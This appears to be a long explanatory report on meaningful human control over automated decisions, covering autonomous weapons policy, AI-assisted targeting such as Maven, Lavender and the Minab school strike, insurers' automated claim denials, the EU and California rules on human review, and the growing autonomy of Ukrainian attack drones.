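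The roboticist Ronald Arkin has challenged the assumption that a human decision protects civilians. Some soldiers kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or revenge, and he thinks machines without these emotions might one day obey the laws of war more reliably. He acknowledged that engineers would first have to solve "daunting problems", such as recognising targets accurately. Even if machines made fewer errors on average, they could still make disastrous ones that a person would have noticed at once.

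### Control graded by weapon and setting

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think that a single standard for all weapons will be either too lax or too strict. They would grade control on five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
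4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks within limits that people set beforehand.

The first two levels would be the default, and states would agree on exceptions based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A veto might be enough for a system that only defends against objects such as incoming missiles. Human approval of the software's choice might be enough for a border sentry in an area with no civilians. A weapon that learns, operates in a swarm or searches an area for a long time is harder to predict, so people should normally keep more control over it.

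This scheme partly defines "meaningful". Its weakness is that every exception needs international agreement. The default would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode, which hardly anybody objects to, until states agreed on an exception for naval guns. The US standard of appropriate judgement also varies with the weapon and setting. It needs no such agreement, but it lets each country judge whether its own weapons meet the standard.

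### When a veto is all there is time for

Supporters of supervised autonomy argue that a veto is enough when waiting for approval would mean being hit. This argument applies well to missile defences, because their targets are objects, the attacker has usually shown its intent by firing, and a delay of a few seconds can kill the crew. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, adds that such weapons are not new, saying in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s.

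Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a human veto for these defences but warn against extending it to attack. They argue that supervision will become a formality as offensive weapons get faster, and that people are especially prone to trust a machine when they can only override choices it has already made. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support the warning. The decades of experience that Horowitz mentions come mostly from weapons with narrow tasks and easily recognised targets, so they are good evidence about shooting at missiles but not about choosing targets in a town.

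### Weapons that nobody supervises during the attack

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can stop it after launch. Wood (2026) calls some versions of the campaigners' standard "bans in disguise" because they require a person to take part in or oversee every attack, which excludes such weapons by definition. In his view, people can exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act, and by tying each use to a particular person's decision.

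He compares such a weapon to a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to keep its owner comfortable. Suppose the owner can change the settings only in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat makes the room too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood says the thermostat was under the owner's control all along, and the owner is to blame for not thinking ahead. He defends only systems that carry out their user's will, not those to which users hand over the choice.

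The comparison works best if the person could have foreseen the harm. In war, the situation may change after launch in ways that no commander could know about. Israel's Harpy, a drone that destroys radars, can search an area for up to nine hours, during which the enemy might move a radar next to a school. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any ten minutes that civilians come close to a target. Nine hours contain 54 such periods, so if they are independent, the chance that civilians come close at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁴, or about 66 per cent.

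Wood's case is therefore much stronger for weapons that act within minutes and in a small area. Amoroso and Tamburrini would similarly allow a weapon to act without supervision if the limits on time and space were so tight that its choices remained traceable to a person. The two sides disagree about how long a commander's knowledge of an area stays reliable. A treaty could set time limits for different settings, which would be easier to check than whether an operator's control was meaningful. Wood also assumes that states use these weapons in good faith. That is fair when arguing about whether a weapon can ever be permissible, but a treaty also has to work when states look for loopholes.

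### Is the loop still a useful test?

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the term "in the loop", not only because it is hard to decide which loop is meant but also because the term sets no minimum for what the person must know or do. He cites three legal scholars, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who counted nine roles that a person in the loop can play in automated decisions. These include correcting errors, taking the blame, and merely keeping a job that would otherwise disappear.

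He also objects that the label draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but safety investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the minutes before the collision, steering control had passed to another console, and the crew did not understand what had happened.

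DiNapoli is right that having a person in a process does not prove that the person controls it. But meaningful human control, the standard he prefers, has no agreed definition, so an army could claim to meet it whether its operators must approve an attack or can only veto it. By contrast, anyone can check whether a person is in the loop or on the loop, because the difference is whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. A rule could also set requirements for how much time operators have to override the weapon and what information they receive.

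Others would keep the Pentagon's categories but fix their definitions. Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), wants the definition to settle cases such as a commander sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether the drones are still attacking the group that the commander selected. A tank at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so the search area could be large and include tanks that were never part of the formation.

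Tan also points to weapons that could act alone but whose users require human approval. The maker of the Altius drone advertises it with an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could change that with a new order or a software setting. The 2012 directive required uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that they would not select new targets after losing their communications link. The 2023 paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons omits this rule, although a drone designed to select new targets by itself would now count as autonomous.

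Better definitions of individual weapons may still leave out the stages where important choices are made. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. If one program finds the target, another recommends the attack and a third assigns the missile, the missile can be classed as semi-autonomous even though software did almost all the choosing. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

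### The UN talks to 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control that responsibility requires.

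The group of experts works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic lists ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI and had consistently resisted negotiating a binding treaty, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. The obvious reason is that they would give up the most. A more defensible reason is that a ban is hard to verify if a software setting can turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one, and a country that obeyed it could be at a disadvantage against one that cheated.

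A state can also support a ban but define the banned weapon so narrowly that the state gives up nothing. In 2018 China proposed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Under that definition, a weapon with a stop button would be acceptable even if no operator could press it in time.

Frustrated by slow progress in Geneva, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. The vote showed broad support for discussing rules but was not binding. In Geneva, the expert group's 2025 draft replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Wood, some states had probably come to see the older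 phrase as too political. The new wording combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' "control" and does not specify how much of either a given weapon requires. The group had until 2026 to finish its work.

### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to Providence, this is the only mention of a human in the loop in Pentagon strategy and policy.

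On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The agreement was probably easy to reach because neither leader had a reason to give that decision to a machine. A fast decision also matters less than in missile defence if enough of a country's weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate later. But the statement is one sentence in the accounts of the meeting, and there is no way to verify that either country is following it.

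The joint statement is also narrower than the American promise of 2022, because it covers the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the information behind that decision. A country could replace an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who assessed warnings, with software and still follow the wording of the 2024 statement, as long as a person gave the final order.

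## People who approve machine recommendations: military targets and insurance claims

Armies and companies increasingly use decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. The person formally stays in the loop, but their approval may come to mean little if recommendations arrive faster than they can be checked. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a senior review of these systems, since a program that only suggests targets is not a weapon.

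### How data become a list

An army's targeting software and an insurer's claims software follow much the same steps. The software gathers records, such as satellite images and intercepted calls for the army, or diagnoses and bills for the insurer. It links records about the same building, person or patient, compares them with a rule or with past examples, and gives each case a label or a score. It then sorts the cases, drops those below a threshold and shows the rest, often with a proposed action, to a person who usually has no part in the earlier steps.

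Whoever sets the threshold can affect more people than any reviewer does. Suppose software scores people from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. A threshold of 90 produces a list of 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly included. Lowering it to 80 produces a list of 5,000, with 750 wrongly included. That one change adds 700 errors and, if the deadline stays the same, leaves reviewers a fifth of the time for each name.

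Like the payment clerk, reviewers see each case as the software presents it. If the database lists a building as a naval headquarters, an officer who approves the strike has confirmed that a naval headquarters would be a lawful target, but not that the database is right about the building.

### Maven, from labelling images to proposing attacks

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the software sorted the footage and picked out possible militant hideouts. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018.

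Palantir, an American data company, developed the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in one picture of the battlefield. The system also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems but could now find a target and attack it using just one, by clicking on a screen.

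In late 2024 Maven gained a connection to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders could then request lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.)

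Maven thus began by helping with analysis and now also helps to choose the action, two of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished. A person still approves targets but has less time for each. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one American targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

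The same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven had matched the efficiency of a targeting cell that employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, compared with two hours if 2,000 people shared them.

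The number of targets struck in a day has also grown. In February 2024, American aircraft hit about 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, some of which Maven had helped to find. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000. Much of that increase is due to the far larger scale of the war. But a staff that can prepare 1,000 targets makes an opening attack of that size possible, and leaders may then ask for one.

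### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used two such systems in Gaza, according to findings published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. One, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former army chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked.

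The Israeli army's Lavender software recommended people as targets. Six unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 how it worked. Engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then scored almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Changing phones often, or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, could raise the score. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list, which at its peak held 37,000 people.

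One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a team of 26 could complete in one working day. Spending five minutes on each person would have taken about 3,080 hours, or a week's work for 77 people. That is not many for an army at war, so lack of staff alone can hardly explain the short reviews.

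If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so the software would produce that many errors by wrongly marking only 0.16 per cent of the people who did not belong on the list. As with Patriot's false missiles, a tenth of the list could be wrong even if the software classified almost everyone correctly. Checking that the target is a man catches few of these errors, because male civilians also pass the check.

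The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently.

The officers' accounts are anonymous and outsiders cannot check them, but they are detailed and include admissions that reflect badly on the officers themselves. The estimate that 3,700 people were wrongly marked is less reliable. It applies a 10 per cent error rate from one internal sample to all 37,000 names, and nobody outside the army knows whether reviewers looked at every name. It is also not an estimate of people wrongly killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

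### The school in Minab

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to White House figures that Klare cites, or about 340 a day. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials who worked on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The officials described a series of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision.

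The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Sources also told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

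The entry went into Maven with the others, and the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir said that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not regard as its job and that Maven may never have had.

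Before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These teams used to review planned strikes routinely, though no rule required commanders to consult them. No team member looked at the Minab site. Commanders can also request "target vetting", a check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

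Unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, the United States could choose when to attack, and the entry for Minab had been in the database for years. Checking each of 1,000 targets for another half-hour would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for 63 people. The investigators listed time pressure as one of the causes, but that pressure came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike.

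### How much did AI contribute?

Early accounts blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times in March 2026 that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, as Klare notes. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists, and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. But by September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg counted overreliance on AI among the causes.

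These accounts can all be true. People made the original mistake years before Maven handled the entry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting has established that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the search for a machine's mistake is too narrow, because AI can amplify a fault already in the data by changing the conditions in which people make judgements.

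That argument is plausible but hard to prove for a single strike, because it requires showing that a slower process would have caught the error. Earlier reviews had missed it, which counts against the argument. But an analyst had seen the changes, and someone checking a recent image for signs of civilians might have seen a school. The officials could not say whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have been enough.

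On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, on how military AI affects human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Her testimony is a good reason to doubt that approval proves control, but it was about military AI in general and does not establish what happened at Central Command in February.

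A day later a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's reasoning that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not adequately verify it, which the mission considered reckless, not merely negligent. The finding rests on the failure to verify, which would be the same whether a person or a program had proposed the target.

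The Pentagon's own report is the document most likely to answer the question. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the 3 November elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require it to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this would achieve little if the Pentagon could keep calling the investigation incomplete. The findings were still secret on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

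A Pentagon official said in a Bloomberg report published by NDTV that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Bloomberg also reported that new targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The official may well be right about Minab. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews usually all handle a target before anyone fires, and none of them stopped the Minab strike.

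### Three hundred thousand denials

Insurers have used a similar arrangement for much longer. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported on PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on each claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, because laws in many states require a doctor to judge whether care was medically necessary.

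Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took him ten seconds to sign 50. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, and company documents put the average time at 1.2 seconds per claim.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours and occupy about 74 doctors for the same period. The approvals look the same in the records either way.

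Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it covers common, low-cost tests and procedures and speeds up payment. The company added that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment.

The reply is partly convincing. A doctor may not need medical judgement to see that a claim has the wrong code, and automatic payment of matching claims helps patients and clinics. But a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill, and an unusual diagnosis can justify a test that is not on the list. Nobody will discover this without reading the file. Few of the errors would come to light later, because Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, according to ProPublica. At that rate, 285,000 of these denials would not be reviewed again.

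Patients filed a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed, including the argument that the insurance plans had promised that a medical director would make the decision. The judge did not decide whether the denials were wrong.

A case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, shows why errors of this kind are hard to count. Patients allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut short their stays in nursing homes, and that patients won about nine in ten appeals. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The patients also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The people who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the error rate among the other 9,980 denials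 cannot be reliably estimated from those 18 reversals.

### Two approvals for a dismissal

Uber's software looks for signs of fraud among its drivers, such as unusual patterns of trips. Several drivers from Britain and Portugal lost access to the app, and therefore their work, after the software flagged them. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that their dismissals were automated.

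Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated each case, and that two of its members had to agree before a driver lost access. A district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that part of the judgment. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and that nobody had talked to the drivers before Uber decided to remove their access.

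The appeal court looked at what the staff did with a case and did not treat the number of people who had signed it off as sufficient. This fits the experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, in which a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. Talking to the driver, by contrast, could have given the staff information missing from the software's data.

### What the law demands of the person who approves

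The Uber drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make such decisions where a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

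The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign off on each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

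In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case involved a German woman who had failed to get a loan after the agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. Under that view, the agency could deny having made any decision, and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

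By the same reasoning, a list of claims to deny could count as the decision if the doctor almost always follows it. The ruling sets no threshold for how often that must happen. If reviewers reject only 2 recommendations in 1,000, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. The rejection rate alone cannot show which, but planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch could.

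Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

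These rules secure information and authority better than Article 22 does. They do not specify how long a reviewer must have, although a company would struggle to argue that 1.2 seconds is enough to interpret an output. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The list covers health insurance pricing but does not mention how private insurers handle claims.

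Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional in California may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. This secures some of the information needed for the decision, because comparing a diagnosis code with a procedure code would not be enough.

In September 2026 California banned employers from dismissing people by AI alone. The ban protects workers whose cases no person has considered, but it does less for those whose manager clicks "approve", unless courts read "alone" as the Amsterdam judges read "solely". A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would usefully have gone further, by requiring a human reviewer to collect and examine other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software for a dismissal. The bill set no minimum review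 time either, but collecting that information would take longer than clicking "approve".

These European laws do not cover the officers who approve targets, because the AI Act excludes military uses and the GDPR does not apply to national security. The laws of war do apply, and they require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission judged the Minab strike by that duty. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so a commander who sets a very fast pace may later argue that no further checks were feasible, though this argument is weaker if the pace was the commander's own choice.

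### When recommendations could prevent errors

People who build target lists by hand also make mistakes, and Minab began with such a mistake. Some targeting specialists therefore want more AI and better connections between databases. Software could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The new targeting doctrine also expects AI to corroborate data by comparing several sources.

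Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets have become schools or clinics since anyone last updated their entries. An automatic comparison finds 4 of them and also raises about 50 false alarms. At half an hour each, staff would need 27 hours to examine the 54 cases, less than a day's work for four people. That is very little work to prevent four strikes on schools or clinics. The danger is that staff may assume the software has cleared the other 946 targets, one of which is now a school.

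Palantir added a function of this kind to Maven after the strike. One anonymous person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies. The claim includes no figures, but it suggests that such a check was technically possible and that nobody had made it a priority before the war.

The same software may be good at comparing records and poor at recognising objects. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Current versions are probably better, but these figures are a reason to use the software to question targets as well as nominate them.

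Insurers could let software pay matching claims by itself but have a doctor read the file before any denial, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Wrongly paying for a cheap test loses the insurer a small sum, while a wrong denial may leave a patient with a bill they cannot afford. Cigna's system already paid matching claims automatically. Having doctors read the other files would cost more, though the company would offset some of the expense if it stopped refusing claims that it would pay on appeal.

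Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mostly use targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A system built for that purpose will not reduce civilian deaths just because it is accurate. If it halves the share of mistaken targets but commanders strike four times as many targets overall, the number of mistakes doubles.

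Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. He told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

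## Drones that finish the attack without their pilot, 2022 to 2026

The staff who approved targets for the war with Iran worked from lists compiled in advance. A drone pilot in Ukraine usually approves a target while watching it through the drone's camera, and may lose contact with the drone before it hits. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both sides have upgraded small explosive drones so that they need a pilot for less and less of the attack. The upgrades differ in what they leave to the person:

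| How the drone works | What the person decides | Last chance to stop the attack | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by radio | Every movement | Just before impact | The drone usually crashes or misses |
| Target lock | Which target to attack, and when to let go | Just before impact, if the link holds | The attack goes ahead |
| Software proposes targets | Whether to accept a proposed target | The same as with target lock | Nothing happens before approval; after it, the attack goes ahead |
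| Search and attack | Where, when and against what kind of target | Launch, or the last contact | The search and the attack go ahead |

### Flown by radio

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) quadcopter. Its pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed, steers the drone into the target by hand, and can turn it away until just before impact.

Many of these attacks fail. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15 per cent, and at 30 to 50 per cent for very skilled pilots. Portable jammers cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. Hills also block the signal, and delays of two or three seconds make moving targets hard to hit.

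Some remedies for jamming leave the pilot in charge. The VGI-9 targeting system has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so the pilot can take over again on the other side. Both armies also fly drones steered through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect.

### Target lock

A target lock lets a drone finish the attack without a link to its pilot. The pilot places a cursor on the target and flips a switch. A small onboard computer then finds the target in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law in which the computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

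*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes a strike that year on a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two attacks by ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then used a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He and his navigator checked the building against a digital map, agreed that it was the target and released the drone. It lost its link during the dive but still hit the building. Lipa was in the loop for the choice of target, on the loop for the first part of the dive, and out of the loop after the link failed.

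A drone flying at 25 metres per second that locks on 500 metres from its target strikes in 20 seconds. If the link holds, the pilot can take back control almost until impact. A test pilot for NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, did so twice in front of a reporter, and pulled the drone away just short of a moving car. But if the signal delay is 3 seconds and the pilot needs 3 more to react, the pilot cannot respond in time to anything that first appears in the last 150 metres. If a jammer covers the last 250 metres, the pilot has 10 seconds at most to take back control. If the link is already lost when the dive begins, the pilot cannot override the attack.

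NORDA's module, Underdog, could at first lock on from 400 metres. By the summer of 2025, software updates had extended this to 2,000 metres. At 25 metres per second, a dive from maximum range now took 80 seconds instead of 16. This gives the pilot longer to change their mind as long as the link works. If the link is lost, a person walking at normal speed can cover about 110 metres between the pilot's decision and the explosion, up from about 22, so someone who was a safe distance away when the pilot locked on could be at the target when the drone arrives. The longer range allowed pilots to commit themselves earlier without anyone having to decide that they should.

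### Hit rates, costs and numbers

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several units and companies agreed on these estimates, but they use or sell the equipment, and a hit means landing within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts may be true, since an automatic lock on the target should help most when the pilot is a beginner or the signal is bad.

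The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 and the module $75, the army spends about $3,300 per hit at a hit rate of 15 per cent without the module, and about $770 at 75 per cent with it. Even if the true hit rate with the module were half that, the army would spend only about $1,500 per hit. This saving helps to explain why so few people at the front object to the module. Pilots can also learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

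Adoption took time. In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). They probably fell short, because although NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common.

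In 2026 the technology spread to larger, fixed-wing drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made drones with a range of over 200 km, in the three months to September, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. Pilots control the Hornet through a Starlink terminal, but a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellites, as a Ukrainian analyst explains in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot may therefore be unable to call off the attack in its last seconds, even if nobody is jamming the drone.

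### Software that proposes targets

With a plain target lock, the pilot has to find the target first, but newer software finds it for them by comparing the camera picture with examples from its training. The software draws a box around anything that resembles a target, such as a tank, and the pilot accepts or ignores the box. According to CSIS, such systems initially recognised targets at about 300 metres, and later at an average of 1 km in combat.

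The pilot is still in the loop, but may have little to judge by. A user quoted by Мартищенко, in *Знайшов*, was delighted that the software can mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. If the camera covers an angle of 60 degrees with 640 pixels, a truck 6 metres long is about 3 pixels wide at 1 km, and no pilot can tell from that whether it is carrying ammunition or furniture. At 250 metres the truck is about 13 pixels wide, but a local jammer cuts off the picture at roughly that distance, so a pilot who waits for a better view before approving the attack risks losing the drone.

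A pilot approving a strike on a truck that appears as three pixels has no visible features to check the software's advice against, unlike the West Point cadets who rejected most wrong advice about aircraft. The software may still be right more often than a tired pilot, and CSIS reports that it can tell some decoys from real targets and detect some camouflaged ones. If it is right more often, its accuracy protects civilians and the pilot's approval adds little.

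### Weapons that search for a target

Weapons of this kind existed decades before modern AI. Israel's Harpy, from the 1980s, flies over an area chosen by its operators, searches for radar signals and dives at their source without anyone approving the individual target. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself. Its maker later produced the Harop, which has a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target or call off the attack. A later design can therefore return authority to people, at least where the link works.

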